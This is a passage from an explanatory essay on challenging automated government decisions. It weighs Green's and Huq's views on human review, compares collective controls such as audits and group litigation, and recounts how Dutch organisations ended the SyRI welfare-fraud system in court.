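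Between these extremes, the agency could combine officials and software only if experiments showed that officials decide better with the tool. Green suggests testing the tool with laypeople first, then with practitioners, and monitoring it after launch. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

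The Federation of American Scientists gives US states similar advice in its 2026 memo, complaining that too many leaders plan how to use AI before deciding whether to use it.

Officials in an experiment know that somebody is watching, and they don't have 400 other files waiting, so the tests could make oversight look better than it is. The weakness of a vote is that most voters never claim social assistance, and they may readily approve a fraud detector that searches only poor neighbourhoods.

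### Huq: a right to a better machine

Green would keep human decisions where discretion matters. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq argues that people should not have a general right to them. He limits his argument to decisions that the state makes in large numbers and with enough past data to make good predictions. He includes welfare, bail and some sentencing decisions, but excludes ethical judgements and most of what happens in a trial.

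Huq first disputes the belief that people make decisions more accurate. He cites several studies in which probation officers made a risk tool's predictions worse by overriding them. Appeals can also introduce errors, because people with correct decisions appeal too. In the invented agency, 95,000 people received a correct decision. If 2 percent of them appeal and reviewers wrongly reverse a quarter of those decisions, the reviewers create 475 new errors, more than the 400 they corrected. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq imagines wealthy parents who persuade a reviewer to raise a low grade that their child deserved.

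The result depends on how often reviewers grant these unfounded appeals. If they grant only 5 percent, they create 95 errors, and the agency ends up with 305 fewer errors than before. A rate that low is more realistic for income checks than for predictions of reoffending.

Huq does not think a person's interest in taking part in a decision requires a human to make it. He argues that where the law lists the facts that count, a person cannot change the result by offering a new reason. If the data leave out something important, he thinks the agency should add it for everyone rather than correct the omission one appeal at a time. He is also unconvinced by the argument that the state owes people reasons, because the state often acts without giving any. For example, the US Supreme Court usually refuses to hear a case without saying why.

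Finally, he shares the worry that automation gives the state too much power, but he doubts that individuals can correct the imbalance by demanding human decisions one by one.

Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision." He means that the system should not rely on flawed training data, should meet professional standards, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical meaning, in which a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent risk have the predicted outcome. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets his position as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

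The argument about listed facts does not cover cases where the agency has one of those facts wrong, as in the housing allowance example. In Huq's own opening example, too, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that a single error does not prove a system is flawed, and that criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions. But criminal courts let convicted people appeal.

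His alternative would also be hard for one person to use. A claimant would have to show that software she can't inspect performs badly across thousands of cases, which is much harder than sending in a payslip. She would need a regulator or an organisation to do it for her.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) answer arguments from accuracy by saying that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Huq accepts part of this when he excludes ethical judgements. He has more difficulty with their other point, that relying on quantifiable data may change the decision itself. Suppose a care agency replaces a conversation about how a man lives with a score from 1 to 10. The task now looks like a prediction problem, but only because the agency has dropped whatever the score could not include. Adding a reviewer would not necessarily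 restore the lost information.

### What individual challenges add

Appeals are still necessary when there are audits, because auditors find only the faults they know how to look for. In the housing allowance example, an auditor would have found that the program's wage figures matched the employer's report. Only the mother knew about the back pay, and her complaint could show the agency what to look for in other files.

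A person also has an interest in being heard, whatever the error rate. When an agency accuses her of fraud, she should be able to answer the accusation, even if the agency is right about 99 people out of 100. Huq suggests that a machine might spare welfare claimants some humiliation, and he may be right about routine forms, but someone accused of fraud needs to persuade a person who can withdraw the accusation.

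The strongest reason to keep individual rights is that institutions may not police themselves. Robodebt continued despite an early legal warning, and the government abandoned averaging only when a court was about to rule on one woman's lawsuit. Edwards and Veale prefer preventive measures to individual rights, but admit that such measures can turn into form-filling. Voluntary privacy seals, which were supposed to certify that companies handled data properly, have a poor record.

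People should keep the right to challenge automated decisions, but agencies should not depend on them to find errors that the agencies could find themselves.

### Acting for everyone at once

Collective forms of control can help people who do not know that anything went wrong. These forms differ in what they can achieve and in how an agency can obstruct them.

| Means | What it adds to individual appeals | Main weakness |
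|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | An error rate that includes people who never complained | The agency may restrict access or ignore the findings |
| Consultation of affected groups | Warnings about practical problems before launch | The agency can listen and go ahead anyway |
| Public register | A way for advisers and journalists to discover a system | Entries describe tools, not cases, and some tools are missing |
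| Group litigation | A ruling that can stop a system for everyone | Slow and expensive, and the claimants need a right to sue |
| Power to suspend | An end to further harm while somebody investigates | The regulator needs staff, money and the will to act |

Under Europe's GDPR, an organisation must assess the likely effects of high-risk data processing before it starts. If the risk remains high, it must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the processing temporarily or permanently. Edwards and Veale thought this could become a very effective way to control unfair systems, but noted that the authorities often lack money and technical experts.

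Suspending a whole benefits program could leave people without money. A regulator could avoid this by stopping only the automated refusals and debt notices, while the program continues to approve payments.

Group litigation was weak in much of Europe when Edwards and Veale wrote. The GDPR allows organisations to act for individuals. Member states may also let organisations sue without anyone's instruction, but then they cannot claim compensation under the GDPR. A 2020 EU directive has since made it easier for groups of consumers to claim compensation, but only from traders, so it does little for people in a dispute with a benefits agency.

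### How a lawsuit ended SyRI

In the Netherlands, a group of organisations went to court and ended a system that individuals could hardly have challenged. Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, linked government records to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing. A risk model gave points for suspicious combinations, such as two benefit recipients who were registered at different addresses but seemed to live together. If the points passed a threshold, analysts checked the case and could send a risk report to the participating agencies. The authorities used SyRI only in what they regarded as problem neighbourhoods.

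The government did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a risk report about them. Anyone could ask whether the register contained a report in their name, but they first had to suspect that there was one. A report could stay in the register for two years.

Several civil society organisations sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, supported the case with a brief warning of threats to the rights of the poorest in particular, according to the American Society of International Law.

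Two writers also sued as individuals. The Hague District Court (2020) declared their claims inadmissible because they had not shown any concrete sign that SyRI had processed their data. Because the law kept people uninformed, it was hard for them to prove they had a case. The court also turned away the National Client Participation Council. This statutory body represents clients in talks with the benefits agencies and the minister, but it had no legal capacity to sue.

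The organisations won on 5 February 2020. The court accepted that the state may link records to fight fraud, but found that the SyRI legislation was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" and therefore violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model secret even from the judges, so they could not check whether it discriminated against poorer people or immigrants. The analysts' check did not solve this, because the method for the final selection was also secret. No independent body assessed in advance whether a project needed all the data it linked.

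The court found it enough that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life, and did not decide whether the report was a fully automated decision under the GDPR. The state therefore could not defend SyRI by pointing to the analysts who checked its results, as an agency might under Article 22.

The court ruled that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that sued, and several cities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit.

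Individual rights could not have achieved this. A resident could not object to processing she didn't know about, and correcting her data would not have helped if the data were accurate but the model was flawed. A risk report imposed no penalty by itself, so she might have had no decision to appeal. Even if she had got her report removed, the model would have continued to score her neighbours.

SyRI also raises doubts about Green's reliance on democratic approval. Parliament passed the law in 2013, when the legislative record contained only a few examples of the risk indicators. Green would have required the agency to publish evidence first, which might have led to a better debate, but a majority could still have voted for the system. A court, not parliament, eventually enforced the rights of the people in those neighbourhoods.

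The victory was incomplete and came six years after the law took effect. The court ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 in costs, so the organisations needed other money for a case that lasted almost two years. Open Rights Group warns that a ruling against one system cannot fix wider problems, and the Dutch court did leave in place agencies' general power to exchange data. It also refused to order the state to publish the risk models or destroy the data. The court found that the claim for destruction depended too closely on individual circumstances for a group action, so residents who wanted their data deleted still had to pursue that themselves.
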